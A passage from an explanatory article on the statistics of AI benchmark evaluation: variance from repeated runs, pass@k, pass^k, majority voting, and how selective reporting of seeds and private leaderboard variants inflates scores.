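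Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. The within-problem variance disappears, but the between-problem variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single attempt at temperature 1, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

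### What repeats were worth on a coding benchmark

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both variances for 16 models in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They took the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and dropped one because some answers to it were missing. Each model attempted each of the other 99 problems five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a short one, at a temperature of 0.3. LeetCode's automatic judge marked all 15,840 programs.

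The most that repeats can do is remove μ_w entirely. Unlimited repeats therefore divide the variance by 1 + μ_w/σ_b², which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34, which narrows a confidence interval by 14 per cent. The highest value was 1.71, which narrows it by 23 per cent. These are results for three of the models with the detailed prompt:

| Model | Score (%) | σ_b² | μ_w | Variance ceiling | Width of 95% interval, new problems (points) | Width of 95% interval, these 99 problems (points) |
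|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 1.71 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6 | 0.188 | 0.055 | 1.29 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7 | 0.218 | 0.011 | 1.05 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Repeats helped so little because models tended to solve a problem every time or never. On average, 80 per cent of the problems had the same result in all five runs. The chances of success were much more concentrated near 0 and 1 than in Miller's example, where they are spread evenly and repeats can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 3.

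Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models and compared each with the one below it. After resampling the problems, they could not tell which model would do better on new problems in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs. On the same 99 problems, about nine of the 15 gaps exceed two standard errors, based on their published variances. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 69.1 per cent and Qwen-Plus 63.6, a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, so Flash-Lite would nearly always win a repeat of the same test. But the data aren't enough to tell which of the two would do better on 99 new problems.

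Since new problems are more informative than repeats, repeating only makes sense if new problems are expensive. Let c_p be the cost of writing and checking a problem and c_g the cost of one answer. A budget B then pays for N = B / (c_p + R × c_g) problems. Putting this into the variance formula shows that the variance is proportional to

(σ_b² + μ_w/R) × (c_p + R × c_g),

which is smallest when

R* = √( (μ_w × c_p) / (σ_b² × c_g) ).

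With Zhou and colleagues' typical values, μ_w/σ_b² is 0.28, and five runs are the best choice when a problem costs about 88 times as much as an answer. The number of runs, R, must be a whole number, so a second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than 2σ_b²/μ_w (about seven) times as much as an answer. Choosing a somewhat wrong R widens the interval only slightly. If problems cost ten times as much as assumed, five runs give an interval only 1.3 per cent wider than the best R would.

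Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot of two or three runs, mainly to estimate the two variances, and then using the rest of the budget to test more problems. The pilot gives only a rough estimate. Two runs on half of the problems gave an estimate of the other half's ceiling that was off by about 0.26 on average, while the typical ceiling is only 0.34 above 1. These results come from one benchmark and one low temperature. Repeats may be more useful at the higher temperatures that many reasoning tests use.

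### Thirty problems and ten repeats

Tests in competition mathematics are much smaller than most benchmarks. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, scores from 20 runs of the same model on AIME 2024 could differ by up to 15 points. They concluded that researchers should average at least ten runs on tests this small. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that on AIME 2025 even two sets of five runs may lead to different conclusions.

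Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other teams had improved by reinforcement learning. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2, trained from it | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
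| LIMR, trained from it | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |

On AIME 2024, Open-RS2's lead over its starting model is less than one standard error of the difference, although the Open-RS team had reported strong gains. DeepScaleR's lead is about three standard errors and is almost as large on the 2025 problems.

Repeated runs on the same problems can't show whether a gain carries over to new ones. LIMR scored 10 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024, a gain of more than six standard errors, but slightly lower than that model on the 30 new problems of AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign that the training had fitted the older problems too closely. Whatever the reason, more runs on AIME 2024 would only have measured a misleading gain more precisely.

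By the variance formula, the 4.8-point standard deviation of the first model in the table implies a μ_w of about 0.07, which leaves about 0.14 for σ_b². Even with unlimited repeats, the model's AIME 2024 score would have a standard error of nearly 7 points as a measure of skill on problems of this kind.

Hardware adds variation that changing the seed doesn't capture. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged each AIME 2024 score over several seeds, but scores for the same model still differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

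### Thirty runs of each reasoning system

Larger tests can also give unreliable rankings. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran every system 30 times on six tasks, including coding, answering questions that need facts from several articles, and writing sonnets. It compared 12 models, as well as ten strategies for using one small model, such as asking for an answer directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or searching through a tree of partial answers.

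On the multi-article questions, the better of two leading strategies won only 77 per cent of head-to-head runs. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, the strategies' averages are about one standard deviation apart. Someone comparing a single run of each would pick the worse strategy nearly a quarter of the time, but someone comparing averages of ten runs each would do so about one time in a hundred.

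Potamitis and colleagues also divided up the variance of the scores on individual questions. About three quarters came from stable differences between tasks, systems and questions. Only 0.6 per cent (for models) and 1.2 per cent (for strategies) came from whole runs being better or worse than others. The remaining quarter is the variation left when the same system answers the same question again, so it is probably mostly within-problem variance. It is close to the typical share in Zhou and colleagues' data, 26 per cent, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the *ReasonBENCH* total also includes differences between tasks and systems.

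Potatmitis and colleagues then tried to make the scores steadier. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 didn't reduce the spread, which fits the findings on rounding and batching. Better prompts raised the average without narrowing the spread, and letting the model reason for longer raised the cost without reliably improving the average or the spread. But some strategies have the model judge its own partial answers, and in a number puzzle, replacing that judgment with an exact check raised the scores and made them vary less.

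### Comparing two models on the same problems

Most benchmark scores exist to compare models. Scoring both models on the same problems usually reduces the noise in the gap between them, much as matching training runs does. Miller therefore recommends pairing the scores, which means subtracting one model's score from the other's on each problem and calculating the standard error of these differences. When both models attempt every problem R times, the variance of the gap is

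(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 × cov + μ_A/R + μ_B/R) / N,

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' between-problem variances, μ_A and μ_B are their mean within-problem variances, and cov is the covariance of their chances of solving each problem.

Pairing also makes repeats more useful, because it cancels some of the between-problem variance but none of the within-problem variance. Suppose two models both have the variances of the 100-problem example, and their chances of solving a problem have a correlation of 0.8. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 7.1 points if researchers treat the scores as unrelated and 4.5 if they pair them. Five attempts per problem reduce the paired figure to 3.2, and unlimited attempts would reduce it to 2.7. Repeats can therefore narrow the interval for this comparison by up to 39 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for either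 model's own score. Zhou and colleagues' limit of 23 per cent applies to single scores and understates how much repeats can narrow the interval for a comparison of two similar models.

Miller's sample-size formula uses the same variances. In one example, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 1,000 questions even when the answers add no noise.

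Error bars are also too small when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error for DROP of 0.44 points in the usual way and 1.34 points after allowing for the groups. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so pooling them gives the wrong error bar. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

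Even a careful paired comparison covers only the conditions the researchers varied. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a system of five language-model agents that answers questions about Korean policy reports. They compared it with a simpler system on the same 100 questions, with three sets of answers from each. On a scale from 0 to 2, the five-agent system scored 0.23 higher on completeness, with an interval well above zero. On correctness, it scored 0.06 higher when the automatic judge was given a record of how the system had worked, 0.01 lower when the judge was given only the answers, and 0.12 lower when a different language model wrote the answers.

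### Agents, where each run is long and costly

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. A single attempt can take hundreds of steps, so repeated attempts take much more computation than they do on a multiple-choice test. Recent measurements conflict on whether repeating attempts is worthwhile.

| Study | Agent and tasks | Runs | Solved every time | Never solved | Varied | Within-problem share of variance |
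|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra, 50 desktop tasks | 5 | 42 | 6 | 2 | 7% |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare* | Small coding agent, 128 tasks | 8 | 10 | 83 | 35 | 34% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1, 32 coding scenarios | 5 | 15 | 1 | 16 | at least 40% |
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 107 planning and optimisation tasks | 3 | 14 | 60 | 33 | about half |

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives its share directly. The other three follow from the published counts.

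At one extreme, *cua-speedrun* (2026) found that a second run added almost no information, because GPT-6 Astra got the same result on 48 of 50 tasks every time. At the other, *ORAgentBench* (2026) found that its agent could solve 47 tasks but solved only 14 of them in all three runs. That estimate is rough, partly because the researchers chose one of the three runs for its similarity to their main results.

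Much of the disagreement seems to come from how hard the tasks are for the agent. Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard give the same result every time, so *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model to expose variation. But the pass rate alone doesn't determine how consistent an agent is. The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare* solved about 20 per cent of its tasks and the agent in *ORAgentBench* about 30 per cent, but the *ORAgentBench* agent was much less consistent.

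A model's total score can also stay steady while its results on single tasks vary. The overall index in *AgentLens* had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, although half of the scenarios changed from pass to fail between runs.

With these shares, the cost formula gives an R* of about 1.4 for the desktop tasks and about 5 for *ORAgentBench* if building a new task costs as much as 25 agent runs. An evaluator who can't add tasks to a public benchmark can spend money only on repeats, but the ceiling still applies.

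The largest measurement uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the score from a single run in that experiment varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points over 60,000 attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that runs diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. With 500 tasks, 36 runs is 18,000 attempts per agent.

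Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, assuming a 5 per cent false positive rate and 80 per cent power. They apply to repeated runs on the same 500 tasks. If an agent solves half of those tasks, the formula gives a standard error of at least 1.7 points when its score is used to estimate how well it fixes software in general, however many times it runs. Pairing two agents' results by task would reduce this error in a comparison between them.

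*EvoWeb* (2026) tests agents on 32 web applications that change over time. It reports standard deviations from three runs of each closed model and notes that they don't cover the choice of applications. It therefore warns that a gap of about 0.01 in its main grade, such as the one between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, doesn't establish a ranking. Kimi K3, like the other open models, ran only once.

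## Success within k attempts, in every attempt, and by majority vote

Evaluators who run a model several times on each problem usually report the average share of attempts that succeeded. They can calculate at least three other scores from the same attempts, and these can differ widely. Suppose a model solves a problem on 60 per cent of its attempts and makes five independent attempts.

| Score | What has to happen | Formula | Value for p = 0.6, k = 5 |
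|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | One attempt succeeds | p | 0.60 |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts succeeds | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 0.99 |
| pass^k ("pass hat k") | All k attempts succeed | pᵏ | 0.08 |
| Majority vote | More than half of k attempts give the right answer | Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ for j > k/2 | 0.68 |

The vote may succeed more often than the table shows, because the formula requires an outright majority and the most common answer can win with less. If no two wrong answers are the same, two right answers out of five are enough, and the vote succeeds 91 per cent of the time.

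The names of these measures are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one agent scored 61 per cent on pass@1 and 25 per cent on pass@8. The second figure is actually pass^8, the rate of success in all eight attempts, because extra attempts cannot lower pass@k. Lambert (2024), writing about OpenAI's reasoning model o3, had to correct an essay that used "pass@" for majority voting.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

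Pass@k comes from code generation, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit it to Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. The result depends heavily on which k programs the model happened to write. Chen and colleagues therefore generated n = 200 programs per problem and averaged over every possible group of k, for k up to 100. If c of the n programs are correct, C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) groups contain only failures, so the estimate for one problem is

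pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The benchmark's score is the average, over its problems, of the unbiased estimate of the expected best of k, with each attempt scored 0 or 1. For a problem with two successes in ten attempts, the estimate at k = 5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78, because 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain no success. Estimating the success probability p as 0.2 and calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67. This shortcut is too low on average because it amounts to drawing five attempts from the ten with replacement.

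Because the formula is unbiased, scores based on different numbers of samples are comparable, though not equally precise. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of one code model used 200 samples per problem for open models but only 20 for models they accessed over the internet. On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' 164-problem benchmark, the standard error of a pass@1 score due to sampling noise is at most 0.9 points with 20 samples per problem and 0.3 with 200.

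*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. The estimate for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n attempts. With six successes in ten attempts and k = 5, it is 6/252, or 0.02. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives 0.6⁵ = 0.08 instead, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

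*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that both formulas require earlier attempts to leave nothing changed for later ones. If an agent cancels the wrong order on its first attempt, the second attempt is a different task unless the evaluator resets the database.

### Two models that both average 50 per cent

Imagine an uneven model that solves half the problems 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. An even model solves every problem half the time. These are their scores at k = 5:

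| Score | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| pass^5 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Majority vote, all wrong answers the same | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote, all wrong answers different | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The uneven model almost always solves a problem from its good half within five attempts, but it solves one from its bad half with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, so its average is 0.70. A programmer with a reliable set of tests is better off with the even model, which will produce a working program for nearly every problem. Someone who needs the same job done correctly five times in a row is better off with the uneven one. The uneven model's user can also find out which half it is good at and give it only those problems.

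The table also shows why evaluators have to calculate pass^k for each problem before averaging. Raising the uneven model's average to the fifth power gives 0.03, a tenth of the true figure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule for attempts that share some hidden condition: pass^k is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power k. Differences between problems have the same effect. Published results fall well above that minimum:

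| Agent and benchmark | Average success | k | pass^k | Average success to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail tasks in *τ-bench* | 61% | 8 | just under 25% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, *CORE-Bench* (hard version) | 22.2% | 3 | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, *CORE-Bench* (hard version) | 15.6% | 3 | 6.7% | 0.4% |

If GPT-4o had always solved 61 per cent of the retail tasks and never solved the others, its pass^8 would have been 61 per cent. The true figure lies between that and what it would have been if every task had the same 61 per cent chance of success, so the agent must have nearly always solved some tasks and solved many others only sometimes.

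### Pass@k needs a way to recognise the right answer

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score obtained when an "oracle" that already knows the tests picks the best of k samples. Codex-S, a version of their model trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7 per cent of the HumanEval problems with one program each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5 per cent of the problems. Choosing one of the 100 without the tests, by taking the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, solved 44.5 per cent. A user without the tests would therefore have gained about 7 percentage points over a single program, compared with the oracle's 40. The difference between these two ways of choosing a program resembles the difference between choosing a training run on development data and choosing it on the test set.

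A model can also reach a high pass@k even if its individual attempts rarely succeed. In one of the paper's example problems, a program from the 12-billion-parameter Codex model is correct with probability 0.005. With 100 programs, the chance that at least one is correct is 39 per cent, but the user pays for an average of 200 programs per success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts and the effort of reviewing them, by the number of successes.

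Faulty tests distort pass@k more than they distort the average score. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, so some wrong programs may pass. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one in 100 of its wrong programs passes by accident. Its average success on that problem would be 1 per cent, and its pass@100 would be 63 per cent.

The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a 679-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one of the 100 works. A team that calculates both scores from one set of samples will probably understate at least one of them.

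### Testing whether a model can do something dangerous

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 bases its biological and chemical thresholds on how much help a model could give. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its evaluations by the capability level they help assess, High or Critical.

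These are questions about what is possible, so one real success can settle them. Someone who wants to misuse a model can throw away failures and try again, but an average would count those failures as if they made the model safer. The best of several attempts is therefore the right score to report, even though it would be misleading in a comparison of products. Underestimating a danger is also worse than overestimating it, because it could lead to a disaster rather than unnecessary safeguards.

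A best-of-k score should be reported with k, especially when every attempt fails. Ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as high as 26 per cent. Even if the true rate is only 1 per cent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But as in programming, a success is useful only to someone who can recognise it. When recognising it takes expert knowledge, the best attempt overstates what a novice could do with the model.

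The same reasoning applies when the attempts come from different people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a biological task. Anthropic describes the highest-rated report and says that no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. A low maximum is more reassuring than a low average, because the average can be low even if one report is excellent. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach the next threshold, but complains that Anthropic did not make clear what score would have reached it.

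### Pass^k and unattended work

In *τ-bench*, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in the shop's database and must follow the shop's rules. A program then checks that the database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer the information they asked for. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so much of the variation between attempts comes from the simulated customer wording the same request differently. They propose pass^k for tasks like this, which require an agent to be reliable and consistent.

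*AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents that help maintain industrial equipment, adopts pass^k because industrial operations require consistent behaviour and retries are impractical. By default, however, it reports pass^1, which equals average success and does not measure consistency.

Pass^k measures how reliably a model repeats one task, which makes it less useful for customer service, where customers mostly bring different requests. The average success rate determines how many of them get bad service. If GPT-4o served eight customers with randomly chosen retail tasks, it would satisfy all eight about 2 per cent of the time, although its pass^8 is nearly 25 per cent. Likewise, the uneven and the even model have the same 0.03 chance of solving five randomly chosen problems in a row. Pass^k is the better guide when the same job recurs without anyone checking it, such as a nightly update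 of a company's accounts, or when users need to know which tasks they can safely hand over to the model.

Pass^k also needs to be read alongside the average. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks of one kind at least once but only 15 of them every time. It solved none of 18 tasks of another kind in any attempt, so its pass@3 and pass^3 were both zero and its results were perfectly consistent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts *τ-bench*'s successor to South-East Asian languages, divides pass^3 by average success to measure robustness. An agent that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and no others would get the maximum ratio of 1.

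*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by average success and reliability by success on every run. To find out whether a change made an agent more reliable, it counts the tasks that the agent started solving on every run and those it stopped solving on every run, then tests whether the difference between the two counts could be due to chance.

Errors in the test itself lower pass^k more than they lower the average. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures among 115 retail conversations and found that 4 were due to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. If such errors affected 4 in every 115 attempts at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 75 per cent.

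### Majority votes and the Grok 3 chart

A majority vote needs no oracle. It submits the most common of k answers, so it works for short answers that software can match, such as numbers, but not directly for essays or code. Like an ensemble of trained models, the vote is a new system, and it takes k times as much computation per question as a single attempt.

Majority voting favours the answer that the model already gives most often. With 64 votes and only one competing wrong answer, voting raises a 60 per cent success rate on a problem to about 95 per cent and lowers a 40 per cent rate to about 5 per cent. The gain on a benchmark therefore depends on the number of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct.

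xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (February 2025) reported a score of 93.3 per cent on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, labelled "cons@64". According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, this stands for "consensus at 64", a vote among 64 answers. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing its consensus scores with a score for OpenAI's o3-mini that came from single attempts.

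| Model | Single attempts (%) | Vote of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6 | not in the comparison |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |

Both Grok models beat o3-mini when their scores use majority voting and its score doesn't, but both lose to it on single attempts. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two models. Grok 3 mini was better on single attempts, but Grok 3 gained 16 points from voting, nearly twice as much as Grok 3 mini. The first column is more relevant to someone who asks a question once, and the second to someone willing to pay for 64 answers, though a fair comparison there would need a majority-vote score for o3-mini too. The single-attempt gap between o3-mini and Grok 3 is less than three of the 30 problems, which is weak evidence about their general mathematical ability.

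Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had copied OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix didn't accept this, because OpenAI's chart showed o3-mini on single attempts beating the older o1 with voting. As with unequal tuning budgets, such a comparison is safe when the model with fewer attempts wins.

xAI had labelled the vote in its post, but labels get lost when others repeat a result. The newsletter article *Grok 3 Scales Up* reported that the Grok 3 reasoning models outperformed o3-mini and said only that they used a "large but unspecified" amount of computation.

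### Attempts per problem in 2026 announcements

Some developers now state how many attempts a score is based on. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the coding scores are averages over five trials unless noted. Anthropic took its competitors' figures from their own published cards and did not rerun those models. Copying an average is much less risky than copying a majority-vote score, because an average does not tend to rise with the number of attempts. Differences in prompts, tools and effort settings can still distort the comparison.

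Vellum, a software vendor, compares two sets of scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can carry out a scientific investigation on a computer. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0 per cent in Anthropic's September 2026 table and 30.0 on the public leaderboard, which used three trials per task. This difference is small compared with the standard errors of Anthropic's figures, which were 3.5 to 4.5 points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent and Fable 5 scored 24.7, a gap of more than four standard errors even without comparing the models task by task.

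xAI's table for Grok 4.6, from August 2026, used a different rule. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* quotes the footnote, which states that scores for other companies' models are "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". Taking the highest published figure favours the competitors, and they had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks. This is a more cautious choice than the one xAI made for Grok 3. But the highest of several published figures may be a majority vote, an average over five trials or one lucky run, and the footnote gives no attempt counts to tell them apart.

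## Undisclosed selection: chosen seeds, private submissions and reporting rules

If a team publishes its best run and states k and how it chose the run, readers can estimate how far the score lies above a typical run. They can also do this if the team reports all its scores, as the gensim notebook did for every pass. If the team reports only the best score without explanation, readers will take it for an ordinary result and be unable to correct for the selection.

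*Reading Between the Citations* (2026) is an example of disclosed selection. The researchers ran each evaluation three times, reported in the main text the run whose verdicts agreed best with those of the other runs, and printed all three p-values. On one measure, information density, the chosen run gave a p-value of 0.022, below the usual threshold of 0.05, while the other two gave 0.070 and 0.180. A reader who saw only the chosen run would think the difference was established, but the three together make it look doubtful.

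### Seeds chosen for their scores

Bethard argues for tuning the seed and separates safe uses of seeds from risky ones. Bethard considers it safe to tune the seed when choosing a model on development data, to build an ensemble from several seeds, or to use several seeds to measure how sensitive a method is to its seed. Fixing one arbitrary seed is risky in Bethard's view. Papers that fix one often do so to make their results replicable, but a fixed seed doesn't guarantee that.

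The list doesn't cover disclosure. One of Bethard's examples of safe use is a paper whose test results come from the "1-best random seed on the validation set". That phrase discloses the selection but not how many seeds the team tried. The omission matters little if the team did choose on the validation set and validation scores are a poor guide to test scores. For the reading model that Bajgar and colleagues trained 370 times, choosing among 50 seeds instead of five by validation score would raise the expected test score by less than 0.2 points. Choosing by test score would raise it by about one point.

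Yuan and Zobel (2025) say in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* that some researchers choose seeds to improve their scores. They trained BERT and four similar models with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks, such as detecting fake news. In 9 of the 11 combinations of model and task, F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) had a standard deviation above 0.075. Researchers have treated differences below 0.02 as improvements. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of five seeds would on average beat the mean by at least 0.087 in those nine cases.

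Failed runs probably account for part of this spread. However Yuan and Zobel resampled the test items, one of the fake-news models had a recall of exactly 0.50, which is the score of a classifier that gives every item the same label.

Yuan and Zobel object to picking a seed after seeing validation or test results. They would accept it only if the same seed were known to work in practice, where there are no such results to choose by. This objection, like those to best-of-k scores in general, is stronger against a paper that recommends a method than against a company that keeps the trained weights.

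### Private entries on a public leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators, LMArena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes.

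Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million Chatbot Arena contests involving 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unnamed variants at once and published only the score of the one they released. From January to March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and no academic laboratory had any.

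Singh and colleagues used simulation to estimate the gain from this practice, and they give two figures, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. Under the formula for the expected best of k, these gains imply standard deviations between variants of 65 and 27 points respectively. The gain therefore depends mostly on the spread assumed in the simulation.

In an experiment on the live site, they also entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. If those ranges are 95 per cent intervals, a provider that enters one model twice and drops the lower score gains about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,097 and 1,059,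 with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the simulated figures because the researchers chose the spread. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain from 50 tests was about 11 points with 3,000 votes per model, which is plausible if the variants are equally good. By the formula above, 3,000 votes between well-matched models give a score a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 would score 2.25 times that, or 14 points, above the average. Ties make the votes less noisy, which would bring the figure closer to 11.

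The dispute is mainly about whether the variants are equally good. The researchers think this assumption is unrealistic, according to the news site The Decoder. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates real differences between variants from the luck of the votes, and argues that a benchmark is supposed to help companies find their best model. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the votes add an error of 6. The winner's score would be about 42 points above the average variant, and about 38 of those points would be real. The leaderboard would mislead someone choosing between released models by only about 4 points. It would mislead someone judging which company has the better training method by much more if one company had 27 tries and its rival had one.

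"Real" here means preferred by Arena's voters, which is narrower than being a better model. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so it can't show what human voters would prefer.

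A leaderboard entry can also differ from the publicly released model. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the released version as a separate entry.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena also denies favouring large companies, saying that any provider may test as many variants as the system has room for.

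Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows each provider to test several variants privately and shares the results only with that provider. When a company releases a model that it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. The policy includes neither change, so readers still don't know k.

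New votes reduce the error from selection, but they remove it only if the old votes no longer count. In 2025 LMArena planned to require 2,000 new votes for providers that had tested more than ten variants. If a score combines those with 3,000 pre-release votes, 60 per cent of the original error remains, or about 7 of the 11 points.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Readers who don't know k can still ask how large it would have to be to explain a published lead. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates this for fixed benchmarks, where every model answers the same questions. If a provider submits its only model, a lead over a rival is significant at the 5 per cent level when it exceeds 1.64 standard errors. If it submits the best of 27 variants, the threshold rises to between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors in the paper's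 examples, depending on how similar the variants are.

Similar variants get many of the same questions right, so their scores are correlated and the best score gains less from luck. If the variants give identical answers, testing more of them on a fixed benchmark does not raise the best score. But on Chatbot Arena, two copies of one model get different scores because they face different voters.

An outsider can't measure how similar a company's private variants are, and even with access to them, the result depends on the method. For one family of models fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the correlation was 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the overall score. The overall score weighted two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, produced 91 per cent of the score's sampling variance. Yang and Chen therefore report a curve showing the largest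 k at which a lead still holds for each possible correlation.

They applied this to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models. In 391 pairs, the lead was not significant even assuming the provider had tried only one model. One of the other three leads would stop being significant if the provider had tried three or more variants. For most neighbours on this leaderboard, the limited number of test questions is enough to make the ranking uncertain, so hidden selection makes little difference.

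### One's own best run against a rival's average

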